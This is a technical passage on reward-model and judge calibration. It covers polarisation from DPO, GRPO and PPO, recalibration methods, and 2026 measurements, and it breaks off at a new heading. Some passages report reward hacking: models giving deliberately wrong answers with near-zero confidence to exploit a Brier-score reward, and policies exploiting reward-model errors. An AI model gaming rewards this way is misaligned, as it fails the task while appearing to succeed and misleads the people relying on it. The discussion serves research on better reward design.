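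Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-sigmoid loss with a squared error around a fixed target. With h for the difference between the log-ratios and τ for the strength of regularisation, the loss for one pair is (h − 1/(2τ))². Averaging over labellers gives a best value of

h = (2q − 1) / (2τ),

which is finite even when q is 1. However, h is no longer proportional to the log-odds of a preference. At the optimum, the share of people who prefer the response is 1/2 + τh, so applying a sigmoid to h would give the wrong probability.

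### How reinforcement learning sharpens a judge

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the policy for good responses and penalises its KL divergence from a reference model. For one prompt, the policy should maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Solving this for r gives the implicit reward of DPO, plus a constant for each prompt.) Z cancels when one compares two answers, A and B:

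π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Optimisation thus multiplies the odds of two answers by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β.

Suppose a judge that answers "yes" or "no" gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and "yes" is correct in 60% of the cases the judge can't distinguish from this one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the odds of "yes" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, which raises its probability to about 92% even though "yes" is still correct only 60% of the time.

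| Probability before | Expected reward difference | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 57% | 77% | 90% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 65% | 92% | 98.8% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 83% | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 95% | 99.996% | Above 99.9999% |

The change increases the expected reward. When "yes" is correct in 60% of cases, a judge that answers "yes" 60% of the time is correct 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and one that answers "yes" 92% of the time is correct 58% of the time. Always answering "yes" would earn the most reward, so a reward for correctness alone does not encourage calibrated probabilities.

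In this idealised case, the judge's log-odds change by (2p − 1)/β, where p is the original probability, so a case with a higher p still ends with a higher probability. Sharpening therefore worsens calibration but preserves the ranking until rounding makes different probabilities equal.

### The Qwen3-4B comparison

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open chat model with 4 billion parameters. The first was supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. The second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and all others 0. The third was DPO. All three used the same 35,000 examples and ran for 1,600 steps.

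Xie and colleagues ran tests on seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other permitted labels. For school mathematics and two versions of a trivia quiz, the model first answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, with "yes" and "no" as the only permitted replies. They used the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

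The averages over all tasks are below. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ECE uses ten bins with equal numbers of cases.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
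| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but their averages support this only for the AUROC of DPO. GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged, and both methods lowered the ECE. They attribute the lower ECE to accuracy rising while confidence stayed high, which narrowed the gap between the two. This is consistent with most of the drop, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points with GRPO and 3.1 with DPO, while the ECE fell by 2.8 and 4.6 points.

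The experiment shows that supervised training can repair an overconfident model and that more reinforcement learning or DPO largely doesn't. It can't show that reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence, because the starting model had already gone through that stage and wasn't compared with the model before it.

Polarisation is clearest in the trivia quiz without reference documents. Each row of the next table covers a tenth of the answers, sorted by the probability of "yes".

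| Tenth | Start: P(yes) | Start: correct | GRPO: P(yes) | GRPO: correct | Supervised: P(yes) | Supervised: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 17% | 0.00 | 14% | 0.12 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.00 | 21% | 0.00 | 14% | 0.17 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 24% | 0.00 | 17% | 0.23 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 34% | 0.00 | 30% | 0.31 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 45% | 0.01 | 44% | 0.46 | 44% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 59% | 0.96 | 67% | 0.64 | 64% |
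| 7 | 1.00 | 74% | 1.00 | 79% | 0.78 | 81% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 82% | 1.00 | 89% | 0.86 | 91% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 91% | 1.00 | 93% | 0.91 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 | 96% | 0.94 | 98% |

After GRPO, the judge gives almost every answer a probability near 0 or 1. The switch from low to high comes where about half of the answers are correct, which is the right place for a yes-or-no decision. In the starting model it came too early, where about 30% were correct, so GRPO improved the decisions. Accuracy still rises from 79% to 96% across the four groups of answers whose probabilities round to 1.00, so the raw scores contain information that is lost in rounding.

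The starting model's scores were also hard to use. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. For the supervised version, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

Two features of the design favour supervised training. All methods were trained on the same tasks used in the test, and cross-entropy trains the model to match how often each label is correct on those tasks. For mathematics and trivia, the DPO data pair a correct answer with an empty string. Labels on such pairs never conflict, so nothing in the data limits the margin.

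Not every released chat model is badly calibrated. Xie and colleagues also tested four other open models without training them further. One of them, GLM4-9B, had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks, but its ECE reached 0.315 when it judged its own trivia answers.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

A chatbot can also state its confidence in its reply, for instance as a number from 0 to 10. This number can become extreme for a different reason. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the reward model.

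They first compared two chat models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm) and one with DPO. On a common-sense test, the models stated a broad range of confidence levels before this training and mostly levels near the top of the scale after it. Unlike the Qwen3-4B experiment, this comparison includes preference training, but it concerns stated confidence rather than token probabilities.

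To find the cause, Leng and colleagues added a line with a random confidence level to responses from RewardBench. High levels were whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low levels were from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, even if the response was the rejected one in its original pair. When rejected responses had high numbers and preferred responses had low ones, the models chose the rejected response much more often.

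Reinforcement learning amplifies such a bias. Suppose that stating 9 instead of 5 raises the reward by 0.5, whatever the answer. At β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of stating 9 rather than 5 by e^5, or about 148. Unlike in the 60% judge example, the chatbot gains this reward even on answers that are more likely wrong than right.

Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. PPO-M trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high stated confidence on preferred responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. With this remedy, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had an ECE 6.4 points lower and an accuracy 2.7 points higher on school mathematics than with ordinary PPO. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

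r = r̂ + 2 (r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If r̂ is 3 and r̄ is 1, stating full confidence earns 5 and stating none earns 1.

PPO-C also lowered calibration error, but its formula still encourages extreme confidence scores. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so it is always highest at 0 or 1, even when an intermediate value such as 0.6 would be accurate. A slightly above-average response gets the highest reward with a confidence of 1, just as an excellent one does, and a slightly below-average response gets it with a confidence of 0.

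### Rewards based on proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule pays the most, on average, for stating the true probability. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study how to combine such rules with a reward for correct answers. In their setting, a model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives f(c) if the answer is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. If the true probability of being correct is p, the expected reward is

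p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

If the reward is f = 1 for a correct answer and g = 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence c doesn't affect it. Subtracting the Brier score gives f = 1 − (1 − c)² and g = −c². If the answer is correct with probability p, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the expected reward is highest when c = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6, 0.26 if it states 0.92 and 0.20 if it states 1.

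The reward for correctness is necessary because the Brier score alone can favour deliberately wrong answers. Under that score, an answer with a calibrated confidence of 60% earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns almost 0. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" and report that it can occur when training on practical datasets.

| Reward | Honest attempt, p = 0.6 | Deliberately wrong, c near 0 |
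|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 (any c) | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Log loss only | −0.67 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness and log loss | −0.07 | 0 |

Log loss remains open to this even with the bonus for correctness, and so does the Brier score if its weight, k, is more than 1. The expected reward for an honest statement under the Brier score is p − k p(1 − p), which is then negative for small p. Tan and colleagues prove that, in general, the scheme must be a proper scoring rule and must reward a correct answer at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero.

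These rewards calibrate the number that the model writes, not its token probabilities. A model trained this way may learn to write "0.6" with near-certainty, and the probability of the answer can remain as extreme as before. If the score comes from token probabilities, the scoring rule has to apply to them directly. Supervised training does this, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule and the training data fix the correct label, so the model can't gain by choosing a wrong answer.

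### Extreme labels

Many developers now use a model to label preference pairs, which often makes the labels more extreme than the model's scores imply. In one experiment in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a chatbot wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst of each five became a pair for DPO. If a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, about twice as much as two random responses. DPO then treats the preference as certain, so a margin of 1, which means a 73% probability that the higher-scored response is better, becomes a label of 100%.

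Anthropic ran into extreme labels in 2022 while developing constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, instead of a person, judges which of two responses is less harmful. The developers trained a reward model on the probabilities the judge gave the two responses. These probabilities were reasonably well calibrated and worked much better as training labels than the same values rounded to 0 or 1.

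The developers then had the judge reason step by step before its verdict. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probability at the verdict was nearly always close to 0% or 100%. When these probabilities were used as labels without a limit, the final chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the developers chose 40% to 60% because it helped more.

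A label of q limits the best reward margin to log(q/(1 − q)), and optimising a policy on that margin multiplies the odds between the two responses by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

| Highest label | Best margin | Factor on the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 58 |
| 80% | 1.4 | About 1 million |
| 99% | 4.6 | About 9 × 10^19 |

The limit restrains the policy but doesn't calibrate the reward model. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a reward model trained on labels of 60% is underconfident and can't distinguish a clear case from a fairly clear one. The evidence for the limit is qualitative. The same reward model was also trained on human labels for helpfulness, so smaller margins on harmlessness give helpfulness more weight, which may account for part of the improvement.

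An alternative is to sample the reasoning several times and average the verdicts. If four of five samples favour the first response, the label is about 80%. The developers found that averaging five samples made the judge slightly more accurate, but it multiplies the compute needed for labelling.

### Drifting policies

Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards high-scoring responses, where Bai and colleagues had found their preference models less accurate. To test how this affects training, they split their preference data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then optimised a policy on one model's scores and used the other model as a check. The two models agreed at first, but as training continued, the one that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. Part of the increase in reward therefore came from errors specific to that model.

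Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues saw an extreme case in two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models, where the KL divergence from the starting model reached about 50 and 85. With β set to 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from the reward, but the total was still higher than in other runs. GPT-3.5, used as an independent judge, rated the summaries from these two runs better than human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries were long strings of words without spaces.

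Drift can also split a histogram. For one Reddit post, the same study lists the scores that a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave to five summaries:

| Source of the summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | −6.7 |
| After supervised training | −3.4 |
| Human-written reference | −1.7 |
| After DPO | 1.4 |
| After PPO | 2.9 |

The PPO summary scores 4.5 points higher than the human one, which implies a 99% chance that people would prefer it. Even the best of the larger PPO models won only about 80% of such comparisons, according to the GPT judge. A single post is weak evidence about calibration, but it shows how pooling responses from before and after optimisation can produce two groups of scores. Plotting each policy's responses separately will show whether this has happened.

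If developers then use these scores to choose pairs for another round of DPO, they train on the reward model's wrong labels as if they were certain, and the next policy moves further in the same direction. A calibration test on the original preference data won't detect this, because the policy no longer writes responses like those in the data. The test needs new human labels on pairs of responses from the current policy.

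## Recalibrating polarised scores

Recalibration turns extreme scores into usable probabilities without retraining the model. It needs a map, a function that takes a raw score or margin and returns a probability, and a set of labelled cases to fit it on. (Label smoothing and score centring act earlier, during training, and leave the probabilities unchecked.)

### The procedure

1. **Keep the raw scores.** Store them as 32-bit numbers, before any sigmoid.
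2. **Collect labelled cases from the population of use.** For a reward model that guides reinforcement learning, these are pairs of responses from the current policy. The scorer's own training pairs won't do. A model that has memorised them orders nearly all of them correctly, so the fit would find little overconfidence to correct.
3. **Split the cases by prompt.** Comparisons that share a prompt belong in the same half, or the test half will partly repeat the fitting half. For pairs, put the two responses in random order, or count each pair in both orders.
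4. **Fit the map on one half by minimising log loss.** Log loss is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true frequency. The ECE is a poor target because it depends on the bins.
5. **Test the map on the other half.** Compare the log loss before and after, and count the errors among the most confident cases. If you are choosing between several maps, choose by cross-validation within the first half, so that the second half remains a fair test.

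### Temperature scaling

The simplest map divides every margin by one positive number, the temperature T:

p = σ(Δ / T).

A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them outwards.

Suppose a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly when the margin is 8. The log-odds of 90% is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, so the temperature that fits these pairs is

T = 8 / 2.197 = 3.64.

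Now suppose that pairs with a margin of 2 are in the right order 70% of the time. The same temperature gives them a confidence of σ(2/3.64), or 63%, which is too low. T = 2/0.847 = 2.36 would give them the correct 70%, but it would also give the pairs with a margin of 8 a confidence of 97%. One temperature therefore can't fit both groups. If the groups are the same size, log loss is lowest at T = 3.38.

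| Temperature | Margin 2 (70% right) | Margin 8 (90% right) | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw scores) | 88% | 99.97% | 0.764 |
| 2.36 | 70% | 97% | 0.492 |
| 3.38 | 64% | 91% | 0.472 |
| 3.64 | 63% | 90% | 0.473 |
| Exact probabilities | 70% | 90% | 0.468 |

The raw scores have a higher log loss than a coin toss, which has a log loss of 0.693. The best single temperature removes nearly 99% of the avoidable loss, so the imperfect fit adds little loss overall. The imperfect fit matters more to someone who mainly uses close pairs, because confidence on those pairs is still six points too low.

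Temperature scaling needs little data because it estimates only one number. The next table shows how far sampling error could move the fitted confidence at a margin of 8 in this example.

| Pairs used for fitting | 95% range of the fitted confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 89% to 94% |
| 5,000 | 90% to 92% |

Temperature scaling fails if the fitting set contains no errors. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and the fitted probabilities become more extreme than the raw ones.

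### Platt scaling and the intercept

Platt scaling adds an intercept b to the slope a, which plays the role of 1/T:

p = σ(a z + b).

Classifiers and judges often need the intercept because their 50% point may be in the wrong place. Suppose a judge says "unsafe" too readily, and 80% of the responses that score 4 are unsafe, compared with 5% of those that score −4. The log-odds are 1.386 and −2.944, which give a = 0.54 and b = −0.78. A score of 0 then means a probability of 31%. Temperature scaling would leave it at 50% at any temperature. The intercept also depends on how common unsafe responses were in the fitting data.

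A map for randomly ordered pairs needs no intercept. Swapping A and B changes the margin from Δ to −Δ, and the two probabilities must add up to 1:

σ(aΔ + b) + σ(−aΔ + b) = 1.

This holds only if b = 0. In the example above, the line 0.225Δ + 0.397 fits both groups exactly, but at a margin of 8 it gives the higher-scored response a 90% chance of winning and the other a 20% chance, which add up to 110%. It also gives a response a 60% chance of beating an identical copy of itself.

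If every pair appears in both orders, the fitted b is zero. If each pair appears once in random order, the fitted b is only noise, and it is better to fix b at zero. If every pair lists the preferred response first, all the labels are 1, and raising b alone drives the loss towards zero.

Judges that read both responses in one prompt are an exception, because they may favour whichever comes first. The intercept then measures this bias. Running the judge in both orders and averaging the two log-odds removes the bias from each pair.

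A curve such as a|Δ|^k, with the sign of Δ, can fit the log-odds at both close and wide margins without breaking the symmetry, as adding a constant would. The two groups above give a = 0.526 and k = 0.687. Two parameters can always fit two groups, so the curve needs testing at other margins.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP diagram, fits a step function that never decreases and assumes nothing else about its shape. It maps each new score to the observed share of positive cases on that score's step. For pairs, the analyst can fit the share ranked correctly against the absolute margin between the two scores, then raise any step below 50% to 50%.

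This flexibility helps when accuracy stops rising with the score. The invented classifier used earlier to illustrate confidence plots had such a plateau. The temperature that best fits its 1,000 responses is 2.24, and it produces a curve that is too steep:

| Size of score | Observed accuracy | Raw confidence | Confidence at T = 2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3.2 | 90% | 96% | 81% |
| About 5.4 | 95% | 99.6% | 92% |
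| About 8.1 | 96% | 99.97% | 97% |

Even so, the temperature lowers the log loss to about 0.23, close to the isotonic fit's 0.22. Adding an intercept would hardly help, because the errors are nearly the same at both ends.

The staircase needs more data because each step has its own sampling error. A step with 100 cases and an accuracy of 90% has a 95% interval of about ±6 points, so ten steps that precise need 1,000 cases. The end steps can also reach exactly 0 or 1. If the 40 pairs with the widest score gaps contain no errors, their fitted confidence is 100%, and a single later error makes the log loss infinite. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each step, which lowers the confidence in this example to 41/42, or 98%.

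The maps disagree most where there are no data. The next table returns to the reward model with margins of 2 and 8.

| Margin | T = 3.64 | Bent line | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | Between 70% and 90% |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 97% | 90% |

At a margin of 16, the expected error rate ranges from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 10, and the fitting data give no reason to prefer either figure. It is safest to cap confidence at the highest level the test half supports.

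Temperature scaling (or Platt scaling for a classifier) is a sensible first choice. A more flexible map is worth switching to only if it clearly lowers the log loss on held-out cases.

### What a fitted map can't repair

All these maps are monotone, meaning that a higher score never gets a lower probability, so they leave ranking errors in place. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A Skywork reward model scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, and Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, at −18.8. At T = 3.64, the confidence that Sock is the better answer falls from 62% to 53%, but no monotone map can bring it below 50%.

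A map also cannot recover scores that rounding has merged. A map fitted to the rounded probabilities from the Qwen3-4B trivia quiz could only give the top four groups of answers the same value, their average accuracy of 89%.

The same margin can also correspond to different accuracies for different types of prompt. Suppose a margin of 5 is right 95% of the time for mathematics and 65% of the time for style questions. With equal numbers of each, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the fitted temperature is 3.6. The scores then look perfectly calibrated overall, but the 80% confidence is 15 points too low for mathematics and 15 too high for style. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in weather forecasting. If a 30% forecast of rain is followed by rain 20% of the time in one season and 40% in another, the errors cancel on average. The remedy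 is to fit a separate temperature for each type of prompt (here 1.7 for mathematics and 8.1 for style), provided the type is known in advance and each has enough labelled pairs.

Calibration on pairs also doesn't carry over to choosing the best of several responses. In one of their experiments, Thies and colleagues used Platt scaling on pairwise comparisons in two real datasets, one of film ratings and one of political preferences. The pairwise probabilities were the best calibrated of any method they tried. When they combined the same probabilities into a distribution over whole rankings, the calibration was poor. Someone who samples four responses and keeps the best should therefore fit the temperature to that choice:

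P(response i is best) = e^(s_i/T) / Σ e^(s_j/T).

### When the population changes

A map describes the cases it was fitted on. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, by LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), is an early test of what happens on other cases. They took one reward model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, and a set of English texts with pairs of summaries. They then translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

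The model was overconfident throughout. LeVine and colleagues did not recalibrate it, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how a temperature fitted on English would have performed. If the model was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. If every pair is also assumed to have that mean confidence, the temperature fitted on English is about 2. The last column shows the result of applying this temperature to the other languages.

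| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence after an English-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 72% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 68% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 71% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 70% |

On this estimate, the English fit would still have removed most of the overconfidence, but about six points would have remained whenever the responses were translated. Translating the responses worsened calibration more than translating the prompts did.

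The researchers also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence fell too and calibration became very good. Mild shifts may therefore be more dangerous than large ones, at least for this model.

The quantity −log(e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) detected unfamiliar pairs with an AUROC of 0.73 for translated responses and 0.63 for translated prompts, which is too low to rely on. It also depends on the absolute scores, so shifting all of a prompt's scores by a constant can make a familiar input look unfamiliar.

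Newer results on RM-Bench suggest that a shift in style can be worse than a shift in language. The benchmark has three difficulty levels, and the hard one tests whether a reward model resists superficial cues such as length and formatting. *WildReward* lists the accuracy of ten models at each level, including these:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
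| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| InternLM2-20B | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

These accuracies imply a minimum calibration error. A temperature never takes the confidence in the higher-scored response below 50%, so the Skywork model must be overconfident by at least eight points on the hard pairs. A temperature fitted to its easy pairs would probably leave a much larger gap, since the fit would push average confidence towards about 89%. For a reward model in use, the practical solution is to label a new sample and refit the temperature whenever the policy or the mix of prompts changes.

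### Calibration measurements from 2026

Recent papers report calibration errors for several reward models, but the errors can't be ranked because the papers test very different predictions.

| Source | Prediction tested | Fitted map | Comparison within the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thies and colleagues | Which of four responses is best | None | Like with like, between Bradley-Terry models |
| *WildReward* | Which of two responses is better | Platt scaling | Like with like if both models had a fitted map |
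| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Whether a response is bad, normal or good | None given | Different training and very different accuracy |

**Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench 2.** Thies and colleagues converted each model's four scores per prompt into four probabilities of being the best response. They pooled all four probabilities from every prompt and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in the last two categories because a small slip can ruin an answer.

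Polarisation alone could produce much of this correlation. Suppose a model always gives one response a probability of 1 and the other three 0, and is right with frequency a. The predictions of 1 make up a quarter of the total and have a gap of 1 − a. The predictions of 0 make up three quarters and have a gap of (1 − a)/3. Together,

ECE = (1 − a)/4 + (1 − a)/4 = (1 − a)/2.

The ECE of such a model is half its error rate, so ranking models by ECE would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Fitting a temperature to each model first would show whether some are better calibrated for reasons other than accuracy.

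The paper's formula for the probabilities also divides each raw score by the sum of all four, without exponentials. Taken literally, it would give the worst response the highest probability whenever all four scores are negative. Elsewhere the paper exponentiates log scores before normalising them, so the formula is probably shorthand, but anyone repeating the test should exponentiate the scores first.

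WildReward's ECE of 2.76% comes from a model trained on graded user reactions instead of preference pairs. The model outputs the probabilities that the user's reaction is above grade 1, above grade 2 and above grade 3. The score is 1 plus their sum, which is the expected grade. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 describe a middling response and give a score of 2.8. Three probabilities of 0.6 give the same score but describe a response with a 40% chance of the lowest grade and a 60% chance of the highest. A difference between two expected grades isn't a log-odds, so converting it to a probability requires a fitted sigmoid.

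Platt scaling stretched raw margins that were too small, which is the opposite of correcting polarisation. About half the test pairs had a margin below 0.2, for which a plain sigmoid gives at most 55%. The other half were right 87% of the time. Since the two versions of the model had overall accuracies of 77% and 78%, the close pairs must have been right about 67% to 70% of the time, more often than the sigmoid predicted. The low ECE is good evidence that fitted margins can measure confidence, but little evidence that the method works for shrinking extreme margins.

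A second model, ArmoRM, had an ECE of 8.81% in the same test. The comparison is fair only if ArmoRM's margins also went through a fitted map, which they probably did. ArmoRM's scores for the Wimbledon answers range from 0.031 to 0.084, so a plain sigmoid would turn every margin there into about 51%. With margins that small in the test and an accuracy of 71.5%, a plain sigmoid would have given an ECE of about 20%.

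**Ordinal probabilistic rewards.** The third approach asks a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and keeps the probability of every digit. In training, the probability that response A beats response B is

P(A > B) = Σ P(A's rating is k) × P(B's rating is below k), summed over k.

If A is equally likely to get 7 or 8, and B is equally likely to get 6 or 7, A has a 75% chance of getting the higher rating. The remaining 25% is the chance of a tie, which must be divided between A and B to get a preference probability. A bounded scale doesn't prevent extreme confidence, because the loss keeps falling as A's ratings move up and B's move down, until A is certain to get a 9 and B a 1.

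A second training stage adds labels of bad, normal and good, and moves the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. The calibration test used the same three tiers:

| Version (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE | ECE divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% | 0.88 |
| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 10.6% | 0.56 |
| Ordinal model with tier labels | 90.9% | 5.2% | 0.57 |

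The accuracy column probably shows how many tiers were correct. The tier labels made the tiers much more accurate but slightly worsened the ranking on ordinary RewardBench pairs, where the second version scored 91.3% and the third 88.9%.

The last column shows how much of the improvement goes beyond accuracy. Reward training reduced the ECE by more than the fall in errors would explain. The tier labels then halved both the ECE and the error rate, so their ratio didn't change. The third version also had an advantage in the test because only it had learned where the tiers begin and end. The baseline is a general chat model, so the figures don't show that ordinal models are better calibrated than Bradley-Terry ones.

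The version with the lowest ECE was also the most polarised. Experts had picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the tier labels moved the ratings of the two sets to opposite ends of the scale. Two peaks are the right result for this sample, but it contains no middling responses, so it can't show whether the model would rate those too extremely.

### Grouping scores into levels

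Viswanathan and colleagues address a different fault, which they call oversensitivity, where a model gives different scores to equally good answers. The Skywork model scored "Novak Djokovic", another correct answer to the Wimbledon question, at −1.3, 18 points above "Farah". Dividing the margin by 3.64 still leaves 99% confidence that Djokovic is the better answer. A calibrated map can't do better, because its only input is the margin, and most pairs with a margin of 18 may well differ in quality.

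They measure discriminative ability, the chance that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than some tolerance ε, and specificity, the chance that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. A wider tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. In their idealised model, where noise is just too small to cause ranking errors between two levels of quality, the average of the two measures can't exceed 5/6 with raw scores, but one well-placed threshold between the levels raises it to 1.

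Their method must find the levels without labels. It scores each response four extra times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, and uses the spread of the results as the score's uncertainty. From this it estimates the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen amount (10 points for the Skywork models). It groups responses if that probability is high enough for every pair in the group, then replaces each score with its group's rank (1, 2, 3 and so on).

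The levels are not probabilities, and a one-level gap may separate a correct answer from a wrong one on one prompt but two similar essays on another. Any real difference between responses in the same level is lost. With the paper's settings, Farah and Sock would probably share a level, which would turn a ranking error into a tie but also hide that one of them is wrong.

Tests on RewardBench 2 prompts with several acceptable answers show the trade-off:

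| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after | Specificity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

The paper calls the losses modest, which is fair for the Skywork models but not for GRM. For GRM, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one fell from 83% to 35%, because a single tie makes a prompt fail this test.

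The levels are mainly meant to improve reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit meaningless differences in score. Merging scores into levels removes some of the differences. Temperature scaling wouldn't help much, because algorithms such as GRPO normalise the rewards within each group of responses, so dividing them all by T changes nothing.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds, then tested it on mathematics and instruction following. They counted 10 of 24 comparisons as significant gains for the levels and none as significant losses, but they excluded differences where the two results' error ranges overlapped. With only three seeds, this is a weak test of harm. On the harder mathematics set, the levels did worse than the raw scores with Skywork V2 at both penalty strengths. Accuracy fell from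 50.1% to 47.8% with the weaker penalty, a drop of more than one standard deviation, and from 51.6% to 33.4% with the stronger one, where a failed run had made the standard deviation 28 points. Neither drop counted because the error ranges overlapped. Some gains also came from reducing the damage done by training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, accuracy on that set fell from 47.2% before training to 39.5% with raw scores and 45.9% with levels. The extra scoring made training take about 15% longer.

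## Setting thresholds on polarised scores

If a developer samples eight responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, polarised and recalibrated scores pick the same response, unless rounding has produced a tie at the top. Most other uses depend on the size of the scores too:

| Use | What polarisation changes |
|---|---|
| Best of several responses to one prompt | Nothing |
| Fixed cut-off | Which cases the system flags |
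| Review band for uncertain cases | How many cases reach a person |
| Average over many prompts | Possibly which system comes out ahead |
| Sum of several reward models | Which model dominates the sum |
| Reinforcement learning | How far the policy moves, and in which direction |

Applying a sigmoid to reward-model scores preserves the order of individual responses but can change the order of averages. Suppose chatbot A scores 2 on each of two prompts, and chatbot B scores 0 and 5 on the same prompts. B has the higher average before the sigmoid, 2.5 against 2, but A has the higher average after it, 0.88 against 0.75.

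When scores from several reward models are added together, the model with the widest spread has the most influence on the total. If a helpfulness model's scores have a standard deviation of 6, a safety model's have one of 1.5, and the two are uncorrelated, helpfulness accounts for 94% of the variance of the sum. The safety model then has little influence on which response scores highest, even though nobody chose to give safety less weight.

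### A threshold from costs

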